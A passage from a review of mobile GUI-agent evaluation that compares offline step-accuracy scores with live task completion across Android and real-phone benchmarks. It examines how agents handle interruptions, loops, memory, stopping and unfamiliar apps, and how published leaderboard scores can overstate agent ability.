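Yang and colleagues scored 17 agents on both AndroidWorld and their corrected version of AndroidControl, using the same procedure as far as possible. R² between step accuracy and completion rate is about 0.70, higher than the 0.47 that Lu and colleagues reported for the original AndroidControl. Corrected labels and consistent testing may have made the offline score a better predictor, though the two samples also contain different agents.

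Much of this correlation again comes from the difference between weak and strong agents. The six agents with step accuracy below 50% completed between 3.5% and 29.6% of tasks, and the 11 above 50% completed between 25.2% and 48.7%. Among those 11, R² is only about 0.17. Their step accuracies range from 52.8% to 64.3%, and the test has only 398 steps, so each accuracy could be off by about 5 points by chance.

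Step accuracy also predicted live completion poorly across agents with different training. The four GUI-Libra models averaged 60.8% step accuracy offline and completed an average of 35.0% of tasks live. Four OpenAI models, working with a separate model that located screen elements, averaged 57.2% offline but 42.4% live. GUI-Libra-3B scored 4.5 points higher than GPT-5 mini offline but completed only 25.2% of tasks live, compared with 40.9% for GPT-5 mini. GUI-Libra's training data include AndroidControl recordings, so part of its offline lead probably comes from training on the same dataset.

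### Written reasoning

Written reasoning seems to matter more in live use than offline scores suggest. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing it from GUI-Libra-3B:

| Version of GUI-Libra-3B | Step accuracy, AndroidControl | Completion rate, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in training and testing | 55.8% | 25.2% |
| Reasoning in training only | 52.0% | 18.3% |
| No reasoning | 48.7% | 12.2% |

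Both scores rank the three versions correctly. But without any reasoning, the model lost about an eighth of its step accuracy and more than half of its completed tasks. Someone who saw only the offline scores might decide reasoning wasn't worth the extra time and computation.

In Qu and colleagues' table, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which reasons before it acts, scored 6 points lower than Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct in offline step accuracy but 4 points higher in completion rate. In a closer study of three models, they found that reasoning improved choices on steps where a model was usually wrong but made it less consistent on steps it usually got right. The losses outweighed the gains when each model had only one attempt per step, but the reasoning versions did better with eight attempts.

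This could help explain the live results, because an agent can often correct an avoidable mistake but may never finish a task if it can't solve a difficult step. Qu and colleagues didn't test that explanation with live runs.

### Newer agents

*MemGUI-Agent* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8B model scored higher than a much larger model offline but lower on live tests. Both models decide at each step what to remember and which parts of the history to summarize. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, was given new prompts but no extra training. Liu and colleagues trained the 8B model on the larger model's successful runs, then compared the two offline on other recordings from the same collection and live on two benchmarks. MemGUI-Bench has 128 tasks, most of which require remembering information, and MobileWorld has 117 tasks in different apps.

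| Agent | Recorded screen actions matched | Completion rate, MemGUI-Bench | Completion rate, MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGUI-8B-SFT | 36.3% | 23.4% | 17.9% |
| MemGUI-Agent-235B | 33.9% | 37.5% | 29.1% |

The larger model matched only about a third of the actions from its own successful runs, even though taps counted as matches when they missed by up to 14% of the screen's diagonal. It may choose different actions from one run to the next, or the matching method may be faulty. The smaller model, trained on 57,951 recorded steps from the larger one, matched the larger model's past actions better than the larger model did, but completed far fewer tasks. Offline scores did correctly show that training had improved the 8B model, which had matched 29.2% of screen actions beforehand.

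Tests of more recent agents show that similar offline scores can guarantee little about live task completion. Yu and colleagues tested four models in the same harness, with and without their Latent World Action Model. It selects among the actions an agent proposes and is trained partly to predict what the next screen will be like.

| Model | AndroidControl, without | AndroidControl, with | AndroidWorld, without | AndroidWorld, with |
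|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.8% | 58.5% | 54.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.6% | 57.1% | 27.7% | 40.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 42.0% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

Without the addition, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B were less than 2 points apart in step accuracy, but Gemini completed twice as many tasks. GPT-5.6 scored higher than Gemini offline but completed fewer live tasks. GUI-Owl-7B ranked last of the four on both measures.

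Offline scores did not reliably predict whether a change to an agent would help. With one addition to the agent, GPT-5.6's step accuracy fell by 1.3 points on AndroidControl, but it completed about eight more AndroidWorld tasks. On AITZ, another recorded dataset, its step accuracy rose by 4.8 points, so whether the change looked useful offline depended on the dataset.

Yu and colleagues also tried two methods that predict the next screen, one as a picture and the other as code. Across all three additions and four models, AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores moved in the same direction in only 6 of 12 comparisons. Several of the AndroidWorld changes amount to one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Among the five AndroidWorld changes larger than 4 points, three were in the same direction as the AndroidControl change.

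### Small samples and related models

Step accuracy and completion rate tend to rise together in these studies, but the results can't establish how closely. If Yang and colleagues' 17 agents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for R² would run from about 0.35 to 0.88. Under the same assumption, the interval for Qu and colleagues' semi-online step accuracy, measured on six models, would run from nearly 0 to about 0.95. That second interval includes both the R² of 0.47 that Lu and colleagues found for AndroidControl and the 0.93 they found for their own metric.

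The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are related. Five of the nine in Lu and colleagues' table are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 12 of Yang and colleagues' 17 are Qwen models or derived from them. A correlation among closely related models may not hold for a model with a different design or training data. The comparisons between GUI-Libra and OpenAI's models, and between the two MemGUI agents, suggest that offline scores are least reliable when only one of the agents has trained on similar recordings.

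The researchers also had a stake in the results, since Lu and colleagues and Qu and colleagues each tested a metric they had designed, and Yang and colleagues tested a training method they recommend. R² can depend heavily on choices such as which models to include, as it does with OS-Genesis-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A test would be more convincing if another group chose the metric and the models in advance, then ran every agent itself in the same harness. Qu and colleagues' study isn't an independent check of Lu and colleagues' metric, because it uses a different semi-online method.

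A single offline score for each agent could not predict which one does better on every live test, because live tests can rank the same agents in opposite orders. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed more tasks than MemGUI-8B-SFT on MobileWorld (38.2% against 17.9%) but fewer on MemGUI-Bench (11.7% against 23.4%). MemGUI-8B-SFT had trained on variations of MemGUI-Bench's tasks, which probably helped it there.

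## What a recorded screen cannot test

Offline evaluation shows the next recorded screen whatever the agent does, so the agent never has to deal with its own mistakes or problems that didn't occur during the recording, such as a sudden pop-up. Researchers use live tests to study how agents cope with such problems, often causing them on purpose.

### Interruptions in MobileBench-OL

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps. The tests used three physical phones logged in to real accounts, because emulators often fail to run such apps reliably or to support logins. A program decides whether a run succeeded by looking for specific elements and actions. If the task is to choose a random profile picture, for example, the program looks for a tap on the avatar and then a tap on "Shuffle". The agent must also declare the task finished, and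 it can take up to three times as many steps as a person needed.

The basic set has 310 tasks in 12 popular apps, with an average of 5.6 steps, and a second set has 340 tasks in 68 less common apps. Sixty tasks need at least 20 steps each, and another 60 require the agent to explore an app, for example to find its customer service page. The last set repeats the 310 basic tasks with interruptions. At each step, there is a 20% chance of a problem, which can take four forms:

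- **Repeated action:** The phone carries out the agent's action twice, which can take the agent past the page it wanted.
- **Ignored action:** The action never reaches the phone, so the screen stays the same.
- **Slow loading:** The agent sees a loading page, although the phone has already moved on. If the agent taps instead of waiting, the tap lands on the hidden page.
- **Pop-up:** An ad, login page or permission request covers the screen until the agent taps the right button to close it.

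All 12 agents completed fewer tasks with interruptions:

| Agent | No interruptions | With interruptions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 56.8% | −4.2 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8% | 41.0% | −5.8 |
| MobileAgent-v2 | 46.5% | 37.4% | −9.0 |
| M3A | 40.6% | 16.5% | −24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 31.0% | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 30.3% | 27.1% | −3.2 |
| T3A | 21.6% | 5.8% | −15.8 |
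| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10.3% | 4.8% | −5.5 |
| CogAgent-9B | 4.2% | 2.3% | −1.9 |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 2.6% | 0.6% | −1.9 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 1.0% | 0% | −1.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.3% | 0% | −0.3 |

M3A lost 60% of the tasks it could otherwise complete, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only two tasks. These figures probably understate the harm an interruption does, because with a 20% chance per step, about three in ten runs of average length would have no interruption.

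UI-TARS-1.5-7B also did best on the less common apps (41.8%) and the long tasks (15.0%). It completed 38.3% of the exploration tasks, slightly behind MobileAgent-v2 at 41.7%.

### Noticing that a tap did nothing

A person who taps "Send" and sees the message still in the text box will tap again. Recordings rarely contain such moments, and in an offline test the message would appear as sent no matter what the agent tapped.

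Wu and colleagues published separate results by type of interruption for six agents:

| Agent | No interruptions | Repeated action | Ignored action | Slow loading | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 61.0% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 60.5% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.8% | 43.0% | 37.2% | 46.1% | 37.7% |
| MobileAgent-v2 | 46.5% | 49.4% | 43.6% | 40.8% | 15.6% |
| M3A | 40.6% | 22.8% | 16.7% | 22.4% | 3.9% |
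| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% | 32.9% | 37.2% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| T3A | 21.6% | 10.1% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 5.2% |

Judging from the percentages, each task probably had only one type of interruption, with about 77 tasks per type. Differences of 10 points could therefore come from chance or easier tasks. Even so, ignored actions clearly hurt M3A and T3A but had little effect on UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) added 24 kinds of problem to AndroidWorld's tasks and tested eight open models, whose completion rates fell by 13 to 36 points overall. Delayed and dropped actions did the least damage for most agents. The researchers suggest this is because agents tend to repeat an action if the screen doesn't change.

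Repeating a tap helps only if the tap was right. When larger text or a rotated screen had moved a button, agents often kept tapping its usual position.

### Undoing a mistake

An agent that opens the wrong chat on a live phone has to notice the name at the top and go back before it types anything. An offline test can't check whether it would, because the next recorded screen shows the right chat whichever one the agent chose.

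In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents leave a workable route and how often they return to it. Their benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in 10 apps. They first mapped the apps as graphs with 2,909 screens and the actions that connect them. Then they ran 11 models on physical phones, giving each model a short and a detailed version of every instruction and allowing up to 15 actions per run. AI models compared video of each step with the map and marked whether the agent was on a valid route, had left it, had returned to it or had made no progress. Human experts checked a 10% sample of these labels.

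Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% included at least one wrong turn or loop. The same wrong turn in an offline test would normally make the whole task count as failed. The table shows the results with short instructions:

| Model | Completion rate | Steps off route | Wrong turns recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 18.6% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 62.7% | 13.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 27.5% | 59.7% |
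| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.4% | 21.3% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 37.9% | 21.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.8% | 21.5% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 24.6% | 80.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 23.7% | 38.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.9% | 29.1% | 68.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 50.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 12.4% | 46.5% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks but recovered from the smallest share of its wrong turns. A strong model may take wrong turns mainly in difficult places, where any agent would struggle to recover. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower recovery rate therefore doesn't show that it is worse at recovering than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which took wrong turns far more often.

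Recovering from a wrong turn seems to help agents complete tasks. Zhang and colleagues compared runs of the same task that went off route at a similar point. Agents completed 25.9% of the runs in which they got back on route within three steps and 12.8% of the others. Some of that difference may arise because small mistakes are easier to undo. Agents still completed only 31% of the 1,301 runs in which they recovered from every wrong turn.

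A fairer comparison would give every agent the same kind of mistake. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, did this with AnTrap, a benchmark of 236 tasks built on AndroidWorld. It can cause ten kinds of problem, including moving an agent's tap away from its target. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. The table shows seven of the 16 models they tested:

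| | No added problems | Misplaced tap | Frozen screen | Loop | Pop-up or app switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | Not tested | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 69.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 68.6% | 63.6% | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5% | 67.4% | 55.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | Not tested | 50.0% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
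| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 59.3% | 42.4% | 35.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 62.7% | 64.4% | 54.2% | 36.9% | 59.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7% | 17.8% | 23.7% | 20.8% | 28.0% |

Misplaced taps did fairly little harm. Gan and colleagues tested 14 models this way, and completion rates fell by about 5 percentage points or less for 12 of them. The main exception was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose rate fell from 29.7% to 17.8%, although it coped well with repeated and ignored actions in MobileBench-OL.

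### Escaping a loop

Some agents repeat an action long after it has stopped helping. *ProBench*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, describes a run in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B had to find three-bedroom apartments in New York City. It set the bedroom filter correctly but failed to recognize that it had done so, and kept opening the filter menu. Other models repeatedly tapped a search box that was already active, because the screen looked almost the same before and after the tap.

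ProBench has 217 tasks in 34 Chinese and English apps and allows 15 steps per task. To save time, the program ends a run if the agent gives the same action five times in a row. The published percentages imply that such runs made up 36% to 62% of failures for six of the seven models reported, and 15% for the seventh, GUI-R1-3B. A few of these repetitions may have been reasonable, such as tapping a button several times to make text smaller.

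An offline test would hide an agent's tendency to keep tapping the search box instead of typing. An agent that would have tapped the box ten times gets credit for the first tap and is then shown a screen with the search term already entered.

AnTrap tests loops by forcing agents through a repeating cycle of screens. GUI-Owl-7B lost 27.5 points and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost 25.8, but GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think lost only 1.3. Gan and colleagues then trained GUI-Owl-7B with reinforcement learning on live tasks that contained these problems. Training with pop-ups and app switches raised its completion rate on tasks with those interruptions from 43.2% to 54.2%, but training with loops raised its rate on tasks with loops only from 35.6% to 36.4%. They suspect the model relies too much on the current screen and too little on its history, which it needs to recognize a loop.

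### Waiting for a page to load

If an agent taps while a page is loading, the tap may land on a button that appears a moment later. AndroidDaily's offline test includes loading screens where the correct action is to wait, and UI-TARS-1.5 matched only 24.7% of the recorded waits. In MobileBench-OL, however, slow loading barely affected UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The two tests may have used different versions of the model. The offline score may also be low because the test counts harmless differences as errors, such as pressing a button that does nothing while the page loads or waiting one step later than the annotator.

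A recorded loading screen also can't show whether an agent waits long enough for a slow page or gives up on one that will never load. In a live test, the agent has to decide whether to keep waiting each time it looks at the screen. AnTrap includes screens that freeze for several steps, which lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by about 11 points and GPT-5.4's by about 15. People's scores fell by less than 1 point.

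### Handling pop-ups and permission requests

A food delivery app might ask for the user's location just as an agent is about to choose a restaurant. The agent then has to decide whether the request matters for the task, respond to it, and return to choosing a restaurant.

Pop-ups were the most harmful interruption in MobileBench-OL for three of the six agents with separate results. They accounted for nearly all the tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost. M3A completed 3 of about 77 tasks that had pop-ups. The test is demanding because only a tap on the right button removes the pop-up, whereas on a real phone the "back" command would often work too.

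In AndroidReality, pop-ups, notifications and similar interruptions lowered scores by anywhere from 2.3 points for GUI-Owl-1.5-4B to 29.5 points for GUI-Owl-1.5-2B. Liu and colleagues attribute the smallest drop to the 4B model's low score without interruptions, but that score was 43.1%, so it could have fallen much further. Some agents closed a pop-up at once, while others treated it as part of the task and spent most of their steps on it.

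Agents sometimes closed a pop-up but then failed a task they had completed without one. They resumed at the wrong point or stopped too early, apparently because the interruption made them lose track of the goal.

Many live tests leave out such interruptions as well. *AndroidWorld*'s tasks run in stable conditions, and *MobileExplorer* (2026) points out that they largely lack alarms, notifications and incoming calls. In *UINavBench*, Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues tested agents on 116 tasks in 36 apps on physical iOS devices, and the best agent completed 40%. The researchers turned off several system notifications and dialogs to make runs repeatable, so the agents faced fewer interruptions than they would on most people's phones. *D-GARA* (2025) instead adds interruptions such as low-battery warnings and location requests to tasks in everyday apps.

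### Remembering information across screens

An agent might have to read a flight number in an email and enter it in a calendar. The number is no longer on the screen when the agent reaches the calendar, so the agent must have written it down or kept the earlier screenshot. Ordinary offline evaluation discards whatever the agent wrote at earlier steps, so even an agent that takes good notes cannot answer correctly if the recorded history omits the flight number. An agent that takes no notes can still succeed if the history includes it.

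*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tests memory in live runs. According to Liu and colleagues, who used it to test MemGUI-Agent, about 90% of its 128 tasks depend heavily on memory and 78% involve more than one app. GUI-Owl-7B completed 6.2% of the tasks, whereas Qu and colleagues found that it completed 66.4% of those in *AndroidWorld*. The *MemGUI-Bench* tasks are also long, averaging 36 steps, so memory isn't the only difference. But even on its tasks of 20 steps or fewer, GUI-Owl-7B completed only 14.6%.

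On MobileBench-OL's long tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B met 45% of the individual conditions for success but completed only 15% of the tasks. The most common cause of failure was a missing or incorrect detail, which occurred in a quarter of all the tasks.

A better history can help a great deal. In the GUI-Libra tests on *AndroidWorld*, adding a component that wrote a summary after each step raised completion for all four models tested this way:

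| Model | Without summaries | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4% | 39.1% |

The two Qwen3 models each completed 10 or 11 more tasks, with no change to the models. The results don't show whether the summaries helped the models remember information, notice failed actions or keep track of their progress.

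Offline evaluation could easily make such an improvement look minor. In a 10-step task, increasing the chance of success at each step by about 2.5% would be enough to explain Qwen3-VL-8B's gain. Qu and colleagues found a similar-sized effect for the same model when semi-online evaluation kept the model's own notes in the history.

### Stopping at the right moment

An agent that declares a task finished too early ends a live run, but an offline test counts the mistake as only one wrong step. If the agent says an alarm is set when it has not yet tapped "Save", the offline test continues with the next recorded screen.

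On MobileBench-OL's basic tasks, T3A declared success without meeting all the conditions in 73.9% of runs. MobileAgent-v2 did so in 53.6% of runs, which accounts for all of its failures, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B did so in 17.4%. These figures include runs in which the agent did the wrong thing and runs in which it stopped too soon.

Some agents have the opposite problem and don't stop when the task is done. In 7.4% of the basic tasks, UI-TARS-7B met every condition but failed to stop. Stopping in time would have raised its completion rate from 46.8% to 54.2%. In ProBench, UI-R1-E-3B never marked a task as finished and scored zero, even on tasks it had carried out correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples of the "complete" action in its training.

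Offline evaluation can detect a model that never stops, provided it scores the final step. The model's offline task success would be zero, but its step accuracy could still be above 80%, because the final step makes up less than a fifth of the average AndroidControl task.

### How far offline tests can fill the gap

Offline tests can show which skill an agent lacks, which a single pass or fail in a live test does not. GPT-4o completed none of ProBench's tasks, but that score alone could have meant it was unable to plan, read a screen or place a tap. Its offline scores on AndroidControl suggest the problem was placing taps, since it chose the right type of action about two-thirds of the time but had a grounding accuracy of zero. With a separate grounding model, it completed 42.6% of *AndroidWorld*'s tasks in the GUI-Libra tests, so placing taps was its main weakness, as the offline scores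 had suggested.

Offline tests can also catch a skipped step that leaves no trace on the final screen. To buy the cheapest wireless mouse, an agent should sort the results by price. A live check of the final screen may accept any wireless mouse, while a recorded test would mark the missing sort as an error. For 68 of its live tasks, ProBench also gives the judge model a description of the agent's actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 27.9% of these tasks, compared with 45.6% of the 149 tasks where the final screen was enough to judge success. Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 27.9% and 40.9%, respectively. The tasks with extra checks may also have been harder.

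Testing a skill in isolation doesn't always show how much it matters in live use. In offline tests, agents are much more accurate when they are given a description of the next action, which suggests that planning is a major obstacle. GraceBench's detailed instructions described a complete route step by step. Agents strayed less with these instructions, but they succeeded in 639 of 1,859 runs, compared with 655 with short instructions. One difference is that an offline test supplies the right description at each step, while GraceBench's agents had to keep track of their place in the instructions.

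Recorded data can include problems too. GUI-Robust, a recorded dataset that Wu and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their interruption test, contains seven kinds of anomaly. A recorded pop-up is enough to test whether an agent finds the close button. Researchers could also test larger text, dark themes and rotated screens by saving the same screens under different settings. These tests would be valuable because display changes caused the largest and most consistent drops in AndroidReality.

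Recorded problems mostly test an agent's first response. They can't show whether the agent returns to its task after closing a pop-up, or what it does if its first correction fails. They also cover only recorded mistakes, which may differ from those a new model would make.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) tests live whether an agent can recover from a recorded mistake. Each case starts where an earlier agent made its first error in an *AndroidWorld* task. Human experts checked 80 of these cases, taken from runs by six models. The program recreates 65 of them by replaying the earlier agent's actions and loads the other 15, which couldn't be replayed reliably, from saved copies of the emulator. In a larger set of 312 cases from 21 models, a language model found the first error. Every agent starts from the same mistakes, which makes recovery easier to compare than in GraceBench, but the test still needs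 a running emulator.

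## Completion rates in emulators and on real phones

The best published completion rate on AndroidWorld rose from 30.6% in 2024 to 100% in February 2026. On real phones, the rate depends heavily on the test. The best models completed 62.0% of tasks in one recent test of everyday apps and 92.2% in another.

### AndroidWorld scores since 2024

The table shows how the highest scores on AndroidWorld have risen. In each case, the agent's developers ran the test themselves.

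| Date | Agent | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Best agent at release, using GPT-4 Turbo | 30.6% |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS | 46.6% |
| March 2025 | V-Droid | 59.5% |
| September 2025 | AutoGLM-Mobile | 80.2% |
| October 2025 | AGI-0 | 97.4% |
| February 2026 | Minitap's mobile-use | 100% |

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes Mobile-use, the agent with the perfect score. Dividing each task among several cooperating agents added 21 percentage points over a single agent. Checking that actions had worked added 7 points, and having the agent reason about its own progress added 9.

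The same agent had scored 74.1% in summer 2025 and 91.4% that December. AndroidWorld's tasks and checking programs are public, so developers can study each failure and adjust an agent until it passes. Part of the rise to 100% may come from such tuning, which might not help in other apps.

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) called AndroidWorld saturated because the highest recent scores had passed 90%, but agents still differ widely when one group tests them under the same conditions. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on all 116 tasks with the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their own agent, Coati, completed 86.5% of tasks over three trials. Artemis completed 77.6%, and FinalRun and Midscene about 59% each.

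FinalRun's developers had published a score of 97.4%, but *AndroidFlux* reports 71.6% from its own run of the agent with Gemini Flash 3.0. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain Midscene's results. Midscene's *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* gives a score of 93.1% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, an older model than the one Ying and colleagues used. Midscene's developers had changed the benchmark to make runs more stable, and they may also have chosen settings that suited their agent better.

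Scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash alone cover a range of almost 28 points:

| How the model operated the phone | AndroidWorld completion rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt written for Qwen3-VL | 65.5% |
| Screen actions only | 69.8% |
| Screen actions and generated tools | 77.3% |
| Midscene's agent, after changes to the benchmark | 93.1% |

The first score comes from *AndroidFlux*, and the next two come from *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026). The generated tools are small programs that read or change an app's data directly. An agent might use one to edit a note without opening the notes app, so the 77.3% doesn't measure only how well the agent operates the screen.

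Developers of recent models also report high AndroidWorld scores. H Company reports 85.1% for Holo4-27B, according to LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results. The published score for Qwen3.8-27B is 81.9%, but the model completed only 54.3% of tasks in the *AndroidFlux* tests. Differences among the highest published scores can no longer show progress, but AndroidWorld can still distinguish between agents run in the same harness.

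### Other emulator tests

AndroidLab has 138 tasks in nine apps with preloaded data, and its programs check whether the agent reached the required pages. Gan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Android Coach*, list results for the same models on both benchmarks:

| Model | AndroidLab | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.6% | 41.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 35.5% | 40.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 31.9% | 32.8% |
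| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 14.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.9% | 14.9% |
| OS-Genesis-7B-AW | 5.1% | 17.8% |

Most models' completion rates on AndroidWorld and AndroidLab differ by no more than 6 percentage points. The exception is OS-Genesis-7B-AW, a version trained for AndroidWorld, whose completion rate there was more than three times its rate on AndroidLab.

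Newer models score higher on AndroidLab. *MobileWeave* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B completed 43% of the benchmark's tasks. MobileWeave-8B, which was trained on computer-generated tasks, completed 63%, largely because it located screen elements more accurately. On AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 47% of tasks and MobileWeave-8B completed 58%.

Kong and colleagues created MobileWorld as a harder successor to AndroidWorld. It has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and many of the tasks are long and involve several apps. Agents can complete 117 of the tasks using only the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) collects scores from both leaderboards. MAI-UI-235B scored 76.7% on AndroidWorld and 39.7% on MobileWorld, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B scored 69.8% and 43.9%, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 63.7% and 12.8%.

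MobileWorld scores have since risen quickly. *Trace2World* (2026) lists 74.4% for Kimi-K3 and 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 82.1% for its 27-billion-parameter model. Alibaba researchers also created MobileWorld and trained Qwen-UI-Agent in an environment built on it, so familiarity with the apps may explain part of its lead.

Unfamiliar apps can lower scores even when the tasks stay the same. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) moves AndroidWorld's task templates to other apps with the same purpose. The tested agents completed an average of 49.2% of to-do tasks in AndroidWorld's original app, but between 30.8% and 43.2% in five others. For note-taking tasks, the average fell from 52.1% in an original app to as low as 17.9% in a different one. AndroidWorld scores may therefore overstate how well agents handle the apps on a typical phone.

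### How real phones differ

Most popular apps are closed-source and run partly on company servers. A test program can't inspect their databases the way AndroidWorld's checks do, so researchers usually need a judge model or a person to decide whether a run succeeded.

These apps also require accounts. An agent may find that a login has expired, or reach a payment page where it should stop and ask the user. Content changes constantly, and a company may test different layouts on different users, so two phones running the same version of an app can have buttons in different places.

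Most large real-phone tests use Chinese apps, some of which combine shopping, payments, travel and other services. Apps for other countries can differ even when the same company makes them, as with Douyin and TikTok. A high score in Chinese apps therefore doesn't show that an agent would do equally well on a phone in Europe.

Some apps try to block automated use, for example by showing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. This can make an agent fail even if all its earlier actions were correct. Alibaba's researchers run Qwen-UI-Agent on more than 100 physical phones and use a scheduling program to avoid phones, accounts and connections that have stopped working. The agent can hand control to the user for a CAPTCHA and then continue the task.

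Their real-phone test excludes runs that fail because of CAPTCHAs, expired logins, network faults and similar problems. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the completion rate will be higher than users would see. If 5% of runs failed this way, for instance, a published rate of 92.2% would mean that 87.6% of all runs succeeded.

### The 2026 version of AndroidDaily

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps. The benchmark has the same name as StepFun's earlier set of 235 tasks, and StepFun researchers worked on both.

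Sui and colleagues chose apps by download rankings and active users, and wrote more tasks for the most popular ones. The video editor CapCut appears in 31 tasks, and the social media apps rednote and Douyin appear in 30 each. Some instructions are precise, such as one to order a luxury car between two given places, while others, such as "play something funny", leave the agent to work out what the user would like. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks (226) have at least three conditions to satisfy.

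The tasks fall into three groups:

- **Information and decisions (173 tasks):** finding and comparing information, sometimes across several apps.
- **Creation and communication (99 tasks):** writing posts and messages or editing photos and videos.
- **Execution (78 tasks):** buying, booking, navigating or changing settings.

Each agent had one attempt per task on a real phone, with a limit of 60 steps and 40 minutes. Sui and colleagues logged in to accounts and prepared any necessary content beforehand. A person watched each run but intervened only for problems such as the screen switching off.

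To check success without access to the apps' data, Sui and colleagues wrote guidelines for each task. These list what the agent must do, what a good answer or result should contain, and what the agent must not do, such as completing a payment that the user only wanted to preview. A judging system called GRADE then works in two stages:

1. A judge model goes through the screenshots and actions in order, recording relevant evidence. This preserves details that may disappear later, such as a price on an earlier page.
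2. The system compares the evidence with the guidelines and decides whether the run passed.

The best model completed 62.0% of the tasks:

| Model | All tasks | Information | Creation | Execution | One app | Two or more apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 63.6% | 61.6% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.6% | 60.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% | 63.0% | 41.9% |
| Seed1.8 | 46.3% | 47.4% | 46.5% | 43.6% | 48.9% | 36.5% |
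| Seed2.0 Pro | 45.4% | 46.8% | 44.4% | 43.6% | 46.0% | 43.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.3% | 41.6% | 43.4% | 42.3% | 47.1% | 24.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 33.1% | 36.4% | 23.2% | 38.5% | 35.9% | 23.0% |
| Step-GUI-30A3 | 29.7% | 31.8% | 23.2% | 33.3% | 33.0% | 17.6% |
| Step-GUI-8B | 29.1% | 32.9% | 23.2% | 28.2% | 33.3% | 13.5% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 22.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.6% | 26.8% | 8.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 21.6% | 29.7% | 9.3% | 20.3% | 25.5% | 7.4% |
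| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think | 19.0% | 23.7% | 10.3% | 19.2% | 22.3% | 6.8% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9.7% | 8.7% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 12.0% | 1.4% |

General-purpose models did better than most models trained specifically to operate screens, although UI-TARS-1.5 beat GLM-4.6V. Sui and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the leading general-purpose models recovering more often after a pop-up, slow page or wrong step. Every model did worse on tasks with three or more conditions. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, completed 58.0% of these tasks, compared with 69.4% of tasks with up to two conditions.

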